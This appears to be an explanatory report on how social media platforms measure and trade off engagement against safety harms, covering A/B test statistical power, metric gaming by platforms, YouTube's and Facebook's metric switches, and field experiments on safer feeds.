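Suppose people use an app for an average of 50 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 50 minutes. Detecting a 0.5 percent change, or 0.25 minutes, requires 16 × 50²/0.25² = 640,000 users per group. Now suppose a harm reaches 0.1 percent of users during the test. The variance, σ², of a yes-or-no outcome that affects a share p of users is p(1 − p), which is close to 0.001 here.

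| Metric | Change to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | 0.5% | 640,000 |
| Harm reaching 0.1% of users | 5% | 6.4 million |
| Harm reaching 0.1% of users | 0.5% | 640 million |

Detecting a given percentage change in the harm takes a thousand times as many users as detecting the same percentage change in daily use. Very few apps have enough users to fill the two groups of 640 million that this requires.

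This puts safety proposals at a disadvantage. A change that cuts time spent by 0.5 percent and the harm by 5 percent might be tested on a million users per group. The test would have about a 94 percent chance of detecting the lost time. About 1,000 people in the control group would suffer the harm, compared with 950 in the test group. Chance alone could easily produce that gap, so the test would have only about a 20 percent chance of detecting the reduction in harm. The safety team would probably report a loss of engagement and no statistically significant improvement in safety, even though the change did reduce harm.

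Safety guardrails can miss small increases in harm for the same reason. A test needs about 40 million users per group to detect a 2 percent rise in this harm. With fewer, a platform may release a harmful change in good faith because the test found no significant increase. If 20 successive releases each raised the harm by 1 percent, the total increase would be 22 percent. A holdout could detect that increase with about 330,000 users per group, but it couldn't show which releases caused it.

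Large effects are much easier to detect. About 64,000 users per group are enough to detect a change that halves the harm. A platform can also measure a more common proxy, such as exposure to borderline posts. If 10 percent of users see at least one such post during a test, detecting a 5 percent relative change in that share takes only about 58,000 users per group. But more common proxies may be less closely related to the serious harm.

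Measurement is also limited by how many views people can review. In Barnett's illustration, where 0.2 percent of views break the rules, a day's sample of 4,000 gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.054 percentage points. To detect a 5 percent difference in violative view rates between two versions of a feed, reviewers would have to check about 1.9 million views from each. Reviewing both sets at 4,000 views a day would take about two and a half years. Even the published quarterly rates would have to differ by roughly 8 percent before sampling error could not explain the gap.

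### Harms that outlast the test

Ofcom notes that some people suffer harm only after repeated exposure, and that the effects of a safety measure can take time to appear. A short test misses these delayed effects, however many users it includes, but it can still detect a fall in time spent.

The experts Howard and colleagues consulted on violent extremism said that much of the material stays below the threshold for removal, and that the harm depends on how much of it a vulnerable person sees over a long period. The worst outcomes, such as terrorist attacks, are also so rare that researchers can hardly ever trace them to a ranking decision.

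Harm can also come from a combination of individually harmless items. Howard and colleagues give the example of a recommender that follows a news article about famine with posts about eating disorders. Reviewers who check one item at a time may find nothing wrong with either.

Holdouts extend the period of measurement, but if a new version drives its most distressed users away, they stop contributing data, and the average among those who remain may improve. A holdout for a safety measure also raises an ethical problem, because it leaves some people unprotected for months. Ofcom raises this objection even to ordinary A/B tests of safety measures. It suggests testing different designs of the measure against each other, or comparing all users before and after its introduction. However, a before-and-after comparison lacks random assignment, so an election or a war could increase the amount of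 harmful content in the meantime and hide the measure's effect.

### Why a small test can misrepresent full release

Most A/B tests give the new ranking to only a small share of users. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, argue that this favours the old ranking. The authors, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, define the bias as

bias = effect measured in the test − effect of releasing the change to everyone

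The bias arises because the old ranking still shapes most of what happens on the platform. The new model learns mostly from people's responses to the old model's recommendations. Items that the new ranking favours may get too few views to become popular. Creators have little reason to change what they make for a ranking that reaches perhaps 1 percent of the audience.

Zheng and Zhao report that when their company redesigned the thumbnails in its recommendation feed, tests before each of two release phases found no significant effect, but later analyses found gains. They also report that changes to the ranking formula did better after release than in testing. They don't give the sizes of these effects or explain how the later analyses ruled out other causes, so the evidence is only suggestive. It also concerns engagement and business metrics, not safety.

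The mechanism should apply to safety as well, particularly through creators. Suppose a new ranking shows people 5 percent fewer harmful posts from the existing supply. After full release, creators would find such posts no longer worthwhile and make 20 percent fewer of them. Exposure would then fall by 24 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.80), but the small test could detect only the 5 percent reduction. A small test can also miss a danger, because if a new ranking rewards outrage, the test will end before creators have learned to supply more of it.

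One remedy is to train each version only on data from its own test group, but Zheng and Zhao say this can be prohibitively expensive. A cheaper option is to raise the new version's share in stages, up to half of all users, and see whether the effect grows. But if the new version is harmful, this exposes many more people to it.

### When the score improves and the harm does not

A safety metric can become less reliable once a platform has a reason to improve it. Ofcom gives the example of a regulator that monitors how quickly moderators remove content. A platform could improve its figure by giving moderators less time per post, but they would make more mistakes. This risk is growing as regulators take more interest in these metrics. Ofcom has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommender changes.

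*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses one way a platform can cheat on a safety audit. Suppose an auditor scores a feed by averaging an automatic classifier's harm ratings for everything the feed shows. The same harmful video can appear with different thumbnails or captions, and the same hateful remark can appear in different words. If the classifier rates one version as less harmful, the platform can improve its safety score by showing that version, even though users see the same harmful content.

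In their proposal, the auditor first publishes a list of which versions count as equivalent. One group in the paper contains four sentences that express hatred of women with different verbs. A trustworthy metric must then meet two conditions:

- **Manipulation invariance.** The score stays the same if the platform swaps one version for an equivalent one.
- **Certification.** The score sets an upper limit on harmful exposure, whatever the platform chooses to show. In symbols, H ≤ γM + β, where H is the share of recommendations that are harmful, M is the audit score, and γ and β are constants. For the limit to be useful, the auditor must be able to justify the constants in advance, and the result must be below 100 percent.

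An average of the classifier's ratings fails manipulation invariance whenever two equivalent versions have different ratings. Burnat and Davidson fix this with a "semantic envelope", which gives all equivalent versions the highest rating any of them received. They prove that no smaller increase in ratings would make equivalent versions match without lowering any original rating.

Three items from their worked example show the difference:

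| Item | Harmful? | Classifier rating | Envelope rating | Value to platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable harmless item | No | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Harmful item, original version | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Harmful item, altered version | Yes | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Suppose the auditor accepts any average up to 0.20. Under the classifier's ratings, the platform earns most by showing only the altered harmful version, and it passes with an average of 0.15 even though every recommendation is harmful. Under the envelope, it earns most by giving the harmful item 7.4 percent of recommendations and the harmless one the rest, which brings the average to exactly 0.20.

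The envelope also guarantees an upper limit on the harmful share of a feed. In the full example, every harmful item has an envelope rating of at least 0.85, so a feed with an average envelope rating of 0.20 can be at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5 percent, harmful. The same calculation with the original classifier ratings gives a meaningless limit of 200 percent, because the lowest rating for a harmful version is 0.10.

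Burnat and Davidson repeated the comparison on 500 randomly generated catalogues. On average, the platform's most profitable feed was 100 percent harmful under the original ratings and 11.6 percent harmful under the envelope. The envelope also reduced the feed's value to the platform by about 23 percent, which gives a platform a reason to prefer the weaker metric.

The size of this gap depends on how Burnat and Davidson built their simulation, and they tested nothing on a real platform. In the simulation, every harmful item had an altered version that got a low rating and earned slightly more, and the platform could fill the whole feed with these versions. The researchers' guarantee fails if the classifier misses every version of some harmful item. For example, if the highest rating in a group is only 0.05, the limit rises to 400 percent. A platform could also exploit labelling errors by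 concentrating its recommendations on the few harmful items that the auditor had wrongly marked as safe.

YouTube's violative view rate is less vulnerable to this kind of cheating. Human reviewers decide what breaks the rules, and the classifier affects only how many views they check from each score band. But at YouTube's pace of review, comparing two versions of a feed could take years. A platform that wants a safety metric for every A/B test will probably have to rely on automatic ratings, which are easier to manipulate.

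## Why is it costly to replace engagement as the outcome metric?

A platform could replace engagement as its outcome metric with a safety metric, if it has a reliable one, or with a measure of whether users think their time was well spent. It would then judge every later change to the ranking by the new metric. Switching has several drawbacks, some of which last long after the switch.

| Cost | Why it arises | One-off or recurring |
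|---|---|---|
| Lost advertising | People stay for less time or open fewer items, so there are fewer places for ads | Recurs while usage stays lower |
| Retrained models | Ranking models have to predict something new | One-off if the data already exists, recurring if it comes from surveys or reviewers |
| Broken baselines | Past results and forecasts use the old measure | One-off |
| New targets | Staff goals, bonuses and budgets depend on the old measure | Mostly one-off |
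| Creators' losses | People who made what the old ranking rewarded lose their audience | One-off, but repeated at each switch |
| A noisier or slower metric | Each test needs more users or more time | Recurs with every test |

### Why some of the costs recur

Retraining a recommender costs the company least when it already records what it wants to predict. A platform that logs viewing time can train a model on last year's logs, but it can't go back and ask people how they felt about the videos they watched.

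YouTube uses the star ratings from its surveys to train a model that predicts how everyone else would answer. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. It checks the model against survey answers held back from training. YouTube has to keep running the surveys because videos and tastes change. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop for researchers and platform staff, adds that some kinds of people answer surveys more than others, and that people who get too many surveys stop answering.

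Surveys also make tests less sensitive. Suppose 70 percent of respondents say their time was well spent, and the platform wants to detect a relative change of 0.5 percent, from 70 to 70.35. By the rule of thumb given earlier, each group needs 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.0035², or about 274,000 answers. If 2 percent of users respond, each group needs about 13.7 million users. In the earlier example, detecting a 0.5 percent change in daily use took only 640,000 users per group. Predicting an answer for every user reduces the number of users needed, but the test then depends on how accurate the predictions are. A new ranking may change how people feel about a video without changing how they behave, and a model trained on behaviour would miss that.

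Other metrics take longer to show the effect of a change. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ravi Iyer, who had worked at Meta for four and a half years. Iyer said that the benefits of ranking by quality took about two years to show up in Facebook's business metrics, and that it is hard to convince people to accept a loss in their current metrics for a gain that far off. A team that waits two weeks for each result can try 26 successive changes in a year, while one that waits three months can try four. Running tests in parallel helps, but the team still has to wait for a result before it can build on it.

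Broken baselines are easier to deal with. In August 2026, YouTube began counting a view of a long video from the moment it starts, rather than after 30 seconds, according to Louderback's *The YouTube Creator Teardown Continues*. A creator whose views rose that month couldn't tell from the count alone whether more people were watching. When YouTube made a similar change to its short videos, called Shorts, in 2025, it kept the old count as "engaged views" and continued to pay creators based on it, Digiday reported. A platform can do the same with an outcome metric by calculating the old and new versions side by side for a year or so. This doesn't help with a new survey, which has no past results to compare with.

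### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until March 2012, YouTube designed its search and recommendations to maximize views. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) gives the example of a viewer who wants footage of a fight, clicks on a thumbnail of a punch, and finds a man in his living room talking about the fight. If the viewer then tried several similar videos, YouTube would have counted each view as a success.

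Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of search and recommendations, proposed in September 2011 that YouTube judge itself by watch time instead of views. *Stretch* (Wojcicki and Goodrow, 2018), a chapter of John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, says the company expected views to fall, which would upset creators. It also expected revenue to fall at first, because YouTube showed ads only before a video began. For example, if a viewer started eight longer videos instead of ten short ones, YouTube would have 20 percent fewer places for an ad, even if the viewer stayed longer overall. To earn the same amount, it would have to charge 25 percent more per ad or place ads inside videos.

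People at Google Search, whose job was to send users to the right page as quickly as possible, also resisted. Goodrow asked them to imagine someone who wants to learn to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it in a minute. Another is ten minutes long and very funny, but the viewer may not have learned to tie the tie by the end. People at Google Search would rank the first video on top, while Goodrow preferred the second. He argued that someone who watches seven minutes of a ten-minute video is happier, by definition, than someone who watches all of a one-minute video. Kleinberg and colleagues question this assumption with their model of overstaying, and it seems especially doubtful for a viewer in a hurry.

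Goodrow took six months to win the argument. YouTube made the switch on March 15, 2012, and daily views fell by about 20 percent. Creators phoned to say the site was broken. Business Insider reported that one creator, who had left a job to make what Goodrow considered misleading videos, complained of having to go back to work.

Other creators misread the new metric. In its 2012 post on the change, YouTube described some who shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others who padded theirs to collect more minutes. Neither approach was sure to work, because the system favoured videos that led to longer sessions across the site. YouTube had to give creators new watch-time statistics so they could see what it now rewarded.

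YouTube's post says that total viewing time rose immediately after the change. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reports that it fell along with views, although the average view lengthened by 17 percent, from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. If views fell by 20 percent, the average view would have had to lengthen by 25 percent to keep total viewing time level. But the fall in views and the increase in length may not cover the same weeks, and Softpedia doesn't give a figure for the fall in total time. YouTube had the complete logs, so its account is more likely to be right, though the company also had an interest in presenting the change as a success.

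Any early loss of viewing was temporary. In November 2012, YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at the time, and reached it in autumn 2016. Online video changed in many other ways over those four years, so we can't tell from the growth how much the new metric contributed.

The billion-hour goal shows why an outcome metric becomes harder to replace over time. YouTube's search and TV-viewing teams had their own watch-time targets, and the company reserved network capacity years ahead to carry the projected hours. Goodrow promised to resign if the company missed the deadline. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, called the goal "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else". In 2016 alone, engineers found around 150 changes that raised watch time, some by as little as 0.2 percent. Even if each had added only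 0.2 percent, their compounded effect would have been a 35 percent increase. Under a different metric, the company would have had to reassess which of those changes to keep.

*Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) gives two explanations for the switch to watch time. Watch time was a better sign that people had found what they wanted, and it was also easier to turn into advertising revenue. Both explanations can be true. The second helps explain why the change paid off despite the expected loss of revenue, since people who watch for longer eventually see more ads. A switch from watch time to a safety metric would probably not make up for lost revenue in this way.

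Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, report that critics inside and outside the company later blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube had by then added viewer satisfaction to its recommendations and was working on a measure called "quality watch time", but had not settled how it would work. YouTube's internal metrics also influenced staff pay, search results, advertising and payments to creators, so the unsettled definition affected much more than recommendations.

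YouTube could not define quality by viewers' opinions alone. Bergen and Shaw describe a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Its audience was satisfied, and any harm would have fallen on other people. YouTube therefore relied on human reviewers for the harder judgements, which is another recurring cost.

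### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. The feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands. Zuckerberg said that watching videos passively did less for people's well-being than talking to friends, and warned that time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement would probably fall.

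The figure most often quoted for this fall, 50 million hours a day, comes from earlier changes. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook changed its video recommendations and made other quality adjustments, according to Fox Business' *Facebook Inc. (FB) Q4 2017 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2018). Zuckerberg estimated that these changes cut time spent by 5 percent. That implies that people had been spending about a billion hours a day on Facebook, and that each of its 1.4 billion daily users spent around two minutes less on average. The changes also contributed to a drop of 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada.

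Advertising revenue still rose 48 percent from a year before, to $12.8 billion. Facebook showed only 4 percent more ads, but the average price rose 43 percent. With the same number of ads per hour and the same prices, the missing 5 percent of time would have brought in about $670 million more that quarter, but the true loss was probably smaller because scarcer ad space tends to raise prices. Zuckerberg also argued that people who come across a viral video are more likely to skip the ads than people looking at something they care about.

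The new goal was still a form of engagement, but it favoured comments, reactions and reshares over minutes of viewing, and people comment when they are angry. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, opens with an email that Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, sent to a Facebook executive in autumn 2018. A BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals were struggling to find an audience.

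Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism because such posts did well. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) quotes their conclusion that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

The finding about reshares is weaker evidence against the 2018 change than it sounds. It shows that Facebook was rewarding an action that harmful posts tend to attract, but such posts may have been just as common among reshares in 2017. The publishers' reports are stronger evidence because they describe people changing what they made after the ranking changed. Iyer, who was at Meta at the time, told Hendrix that many publishers said they were publishing things they weren't proud of because of the company's incentives. None of this evidence measures the size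 of the effect, which would require a comparison with a feed that had kept the old goal.

Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg was reluctant to accept some of the staff's proposed fixes when those fixes would have lowered the new metric. Facebook had adopted the metric partly for the sake of users' well-being, but it became another number for teams to protect. But Jonathan Stray, a researcher who took part in the same interview with Hendrix, said that Facebook did remove some engagement predictions, probably those for comments and reshares, from its ranking of political posts.

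YouTube's new metric made one kind of deception less profitable, because a misleading thumbnail can get people to click but rarely keeps them watching for ten minutes, whereas Facebook's seems to have made one kind of hostility more profitable. Both companies could measure the new behaviour immediately and for every user, so they avoided the slow, noisy tests that a safety metric would involve.

### What the platforms say they optimise now

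Current practice differs from both episodes. Todd Beaupré of YouTube, quoted in OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most*, says that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value", so the company looks at many. The mix varies by person and device. For instance, time spent might count differently on a television than on a phone, where it is easier to press the like button.

Meta's statements are harder to reconcile. In 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that a 5 percent fall in time spent showed how serious the company was about its users' well-being. In 2023, Arcamona and colleagues denied that Instagram tries to maximise time in the app. But on its July 2025 results call, Meta credited better recommendations with raising time spent by 5 percent on Facebook and 6 percent on Instagram in a single quarter.

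Neither company makes clear in these statements which metric decides whether a change goes ahead.

### Would subscriptions remove the conflict?

Lost advertising revenue is the cost that depends most on how a platform earns its money. An advertising platform usually earns more when people stay longer, while a subscription service charges the same fee however long they stay. Suppose two services make the same two changes to their feeds, with ad load, ad prices and fees fixed. The percentages in this example are invented.

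| Change | Time per user | Number of users | Advertising revenue | Subscription revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demote clickbait | −3% | +1% | −2% | +1% |
| Demote sensitive posts | −2% | −1% | −3% | −1% |

The subscription service gains from demoting clickbait, while the advertising service loses. Both lose from demoting sensitive posts, although the subscription service loses less. A subscription service therefore has no reason to keep people scrolling for its own sake, but it still has a reason to show them harmful things that bring them back.

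Kleinberg and colleagues' model can be extended to make the same comparison. In the earlier example, an app that earns money from each item would make its content more moreish until sessions were worth nothing to users. If the app charged for entry instead, a far-sighted user would pay at most what the session is worth to them, so the app would earn most by leaving moreishness at zero. As before, the result depends on users foreseeing how much they will overstay.

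*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models moderation on a platform where people both read and post, and some are more extreme than others. Removing extreme posts can attract less extreme users, but it puts off the people who wrote them. In this model, a platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate than one funded by subscriptions, but it moderates less aggressively when it does. Better moderation technology always benefits the subscription platform but doesn't necessarily benefit the advertising one. The model therefore doesn't establish which kind of funding generally makes a platform safer. It also covers only the removal of posts, and a ranking system can promote a harmful post that nobody has removed.

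Subscription services also watch engagement closely. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) studied two million Netflix users choosing among about 7,000 titles. They measure the recommender's value to Netflix by engagement and the variety of what people watch, because both correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and retention. To estimate that value, they modeled how people choose what to watch and used the model to simulate other recommenders.

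| Replacement for the current recommender | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The researchers checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly showed people more or less of certain categories. The model's predictions of which titles people would substitute for one another had a 0.86 correlation with the experiment's results. The researchers, who all worked for Netflix as employees or contractors, consider the losses large for the business but make no precise claim about how much the recommender benefits viewers.

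An engineer at Netflix whose change reduced viewing by 4 percent would therefore have to justify it, just as an engineer at YouTube would. But Netflix values engagement as evidence that subscribers will stay. If it found that watching a fourth episode late at night did not improve retention, it would have no reason to encourage that, whereas an advertising platform could still make money by showing ads with the episode. The researchers' model partly reflects this, since it records at most one title per person per day.

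Netflix is also an easy case, because its recommender ranks a catalogue the company chose rather than posts from a billion strangers. Its experience is weak evidence about whether a subscription-funded Facebook would show people less hostility. Partnership on AI notes that engagement serves a business's goals whether the money comes from advertisements, subscriptions or donations, because nobody uses a system they don't engage with. Even the BBC, which has a public-service mission, relies on engagement in its recommendations.

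Changing the source of funding would also be far more expensive than changing the metric. Meta earns 18 cents a day from advertising per daily user, or about $5.50 a month. If only one user in ten agreed to pay, the company would have to charge each paying user about $55 a month to earn the same amount.

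## What happens to engagement and revenue when a feed is made safer?

Facebook's late 2017 figure of a 5 percent fall in time spent was the company's own estimate of the combined effect of several changes. Randomised experiments give better evidence of how a particular change affects time spent. Researchers outside the platforms have run several by asking volunteers to install browser extensions, which can hide or reorder posts without the platform's help. A few platforms have also let academics study changes to the feeds themselves. The measured effects on time spent range from a 35 percent fall to a small rise, and much of that variation comes from how blunt the change was.

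### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads aimed at American adults on desktop computers. A browser extension recorded participants' normal use for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants.

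A classifier estimated what fraction of people would call each post or comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, usually within half a second. This removed 6.6 percent of the content the platforms would have shown and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 percent.

| Platform | Active time per day | Ads per day |
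|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −1.3 minutes (−9.2%) | −2.3 (−27%) |
| YouTube | −0.6 minutes (−6.8%) | not measured |
| Twitter | −0.4 minutes, within the range of chance | −0.6 (−5.7%), borderline |

The posts below moved up to fill the gaps left by hidden posts, so people did not run out of things to read. The ad counts include the few ads that the extension hid, so the drop in ads reflects what people did. On Facebook, the number of ads fell about three times as much as time spent. Facebook places its ads between posts in the main feed, and people got through 25 percent fewer of those posts.

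Some of the lost time went to competitors. Participants whose feeds had toxic posts removed spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other social sites, such as Reddit, an increase of 22 percent. A platform may therefore lose more if it cleans up its feed on its own than if its rivals do the same.

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing extra for it. When asked how much they would want to be paid to read more posts of the same kind, people seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one, though profanity made no difference. This fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people can engage more with something that leaves them worse off.

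The main weakness of the field experiment is its small size. The fall in the researchers' combined measure of engagement is clear under their preferred statistical method but only borderline under a more cautious one. The result for Facebook holds up better. The extension worked only on computers, where participants said they did about 56 percent of their Facebook browsing, and the fall in engagement might be larger or smaller on phones.

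### Turning off personalisation

The 35 percent loss comes from a much blunter change. In February 2023, an Indian platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million monthly users, began showing 2 million randomly chosen people random posts in their language instead of a personalised feed. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, compared about 63,000 active Hindi-language users in this group with about 169,000 who kept the normal feed.

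In the first month, the random feed reduced views of toxic posts by 27 percent and time on the app by 35 percent, or about 2.5 hours out of 7. Total posts viewed fell by 14 percent, and views of toxic posts would have fallen by the same percentage if the mix of posts had not changed. So roughly half of the reduction in views of toxic posts came from people viewing fewer posts overall, and the rest came from a smaller share of toxic posts in the feed.

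The random feed reduced toxic views on average, but it increased them for some users. Among people who had previously seen the most toxic content, toxic views fell by 49 percent from 38 a month. People who had previously seen the least went from about 10 toxic posts a month to 13, because a random selection moves everyone towards the average. Users also became 18 percent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, so toxic shares fell by less than toxic views.

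Very little of the 35 percent should be attributed to making the feed safer. A random feed is worse at finding everything people like, including the greetings and religious posts that are most popular on this platform. The experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed far more toxicity and reduced time spent by much less, because it left the rest of the feed alone. The two studies cover different platforms and countries, but the contrast is large enough that how a feed is made safer probably matters more than the differences between users.

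A chronological feed is less drastic than a random one, since people still see accounts they chose to follow. Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics to give consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) found that time spent fell by about a fifth on Facebook and about a tenth on Instagram. Facebook users saw less uncivil content, but users of both platforms saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so whether the new feed was safer depends on which harm one counts.

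X seems to be different. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues in which people used X more after switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one, but switching the other way did not cause a comparable drop. Accounts that people had discovered through the ranked feed may have kept them coming back, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest drop.

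### Promoting constructive posts

Platforms can also add or promote better posts, and this seems to cost very little time. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They chose three from a competition among researchers and added two of their own:

- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
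- Another did the same but also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted would interest both sides.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 desktop users, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings. Averaged over the five alternative rankings, daily time fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one, a measure of hostility between parties, narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. It narrowed most under the design that added news and the one that also moved down insults and outrage.

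The increase in time spent on X is surprising, because if X's ranking already maximized that time, no rearrangement of the feed could have increased it. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms aren't always on the Pareto frontier between what is good for society and what is good for business, so some changes can improve both. That is plausible, but X may be optimizing for something other than desktop time, such as replies or phone use. A gain in desktop time could then come with a loss that the extension didn't record. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team wrote in its announcement of the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it didn't know why the platforms differed.

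People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that got extra news or stereotype-challenging posts. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read and that the extension may have replaced some posts people valued. The feed changes were first versions that the team had not refined through user testing, so a platform could probably do better. But the experiment changed only desktop feeds and had small effects on hostility, so a stronger version might reduce time on the platforms more.

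### A campaign against late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that late-night use rose when one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce it. More than 400 million people use the platform each day, and a typical user spends about 1.8 hours on it. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record videos of less than 30 seconds telling viewers, in a friendly way, that it was late and time to sleep.

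The platform ranks videos with a value model. From April 29 to May 6, between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to the score of every reminder video for a random 10 percent of users. The bonus made a reminder more likely to rank above the other candidates but didn't guarantee that one would appear. Once a reminder had appeared in someone's feed, the bonus stopped, so each person got at most one extra video out of roughly 400 a day.

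Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from this group and 100,000 from the rest. About 18.5 percent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the second.

| Measure | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | still +3.6% in week 8 |
| Total use | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% in weeks 1 to 6, then no detectable effect |
| Live-stream viewing | no detectable change | no detectable change |

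These averages include everyone in the group, most of whom never got a reminder. To estimate the effect on people who saw one because of the bonus, the researchers divided the averages by the 16-point difference in exposure. For these people, total use rose by about 13.5 percent and late-night use by 93 percent. Among users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the groups did not differ, which suggests the random assignment worked.

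Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". A recommender learns about people's tastes mainly from their responses to what it shows them. If it underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it shows that person few celebrity videos and gets little evidence that it was wrong. The bonus put a celebrity video in front of people who would not otherwise have seen one. When they responded well, the system used this new data to change their recommendations, and it kept using the data after the campaign ended.

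Some good evidence supports this account. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to games was 3.9 percent larger than in the control group. Anime's share was 2.5 percent larger, and books' share was 2.4 percent smaller. The categories that gained most tended to be the ones that fans of celebrity videos already watched.

After the reminders, people watched a higher share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, and the increase was not clearly larger in categories close to celebrity entertainment. It should have been larger there if the reminders had worked as advertising for celebrities. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, did not increase, so it is less likely that the celebrities simply made people fonder of the app.

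Luo and colleagues did not observe the recommender's estimates directly, and the shifts in the feed look small for such a large effect. During the campaign, celebrity videos rose from 2.03 percent of recommendations to about 2.06 percent, which is unlikely to have kept many people up late. The researchers think the system also got better at choosing videos within each category, but they infer this from the higher viewing rates. They expected the feed to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Their results follow that pattern, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. Habit may also explain part of the lasting effect, since someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing it.

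Whatever the cause, the campaign failed at its purpose. It would have looked like a success in an A/B test if the platform had measured total use, but measuring late-night use would have revealed the failure within a week. Luo and colleagues did not measure revenue, which on this platform comes from advertising, commissions on gifts to live-streamers and product sales.

### Do the losses last?

People who favour safer feeds often argue that a short-run loss of engagement leads to a gain later, because users who have better experiences stay longer. Suppose a change immediately cuts time per user by 2 percent, but also reduces the share of users who leave each month from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. A two-week test would show a loss of almost 2 percent. After six months, the group with the change would be 0.8 percent behind in total monthly time, and after ten months it would draw level. After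 two years it would be 2.9 percent ahead. These numbers are invented and leave out new users, but they show how a short test and a long-running holdout can both be accurate and still give opposite results.

A large platform could detect the difference in departures within two weeks instead of waiting ten months. About 160,000 users per group would be enough, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes given earlier. But staff would have to look at departures separately and trust that the difference would continue.

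*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a real case of such a reversal in Google's search ads. Showing more ads raises revenue at first, but if the ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them. To measure this, the researchers showed two groups different ads for a time, then showed both the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned. Google used the findings to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

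In 2022, Facebook's analysts described a similar result with notifications. The company sent some users only the notifications most relevant to them. These users visited less at first, but after about a year they were using the app more than people who still got all their notifications.

Not everything users dislike eventually drives them away, however. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026), an extension hid 82 percent of the ads that some Facebook users would have seen. Their time on Facebook rose by only 6 percent over six weeks, and the effect on engagement did not grow when the researchers continued for 19 weeks. This doesn't directly contradict the Google study, which measured clicks on ads rather than time.

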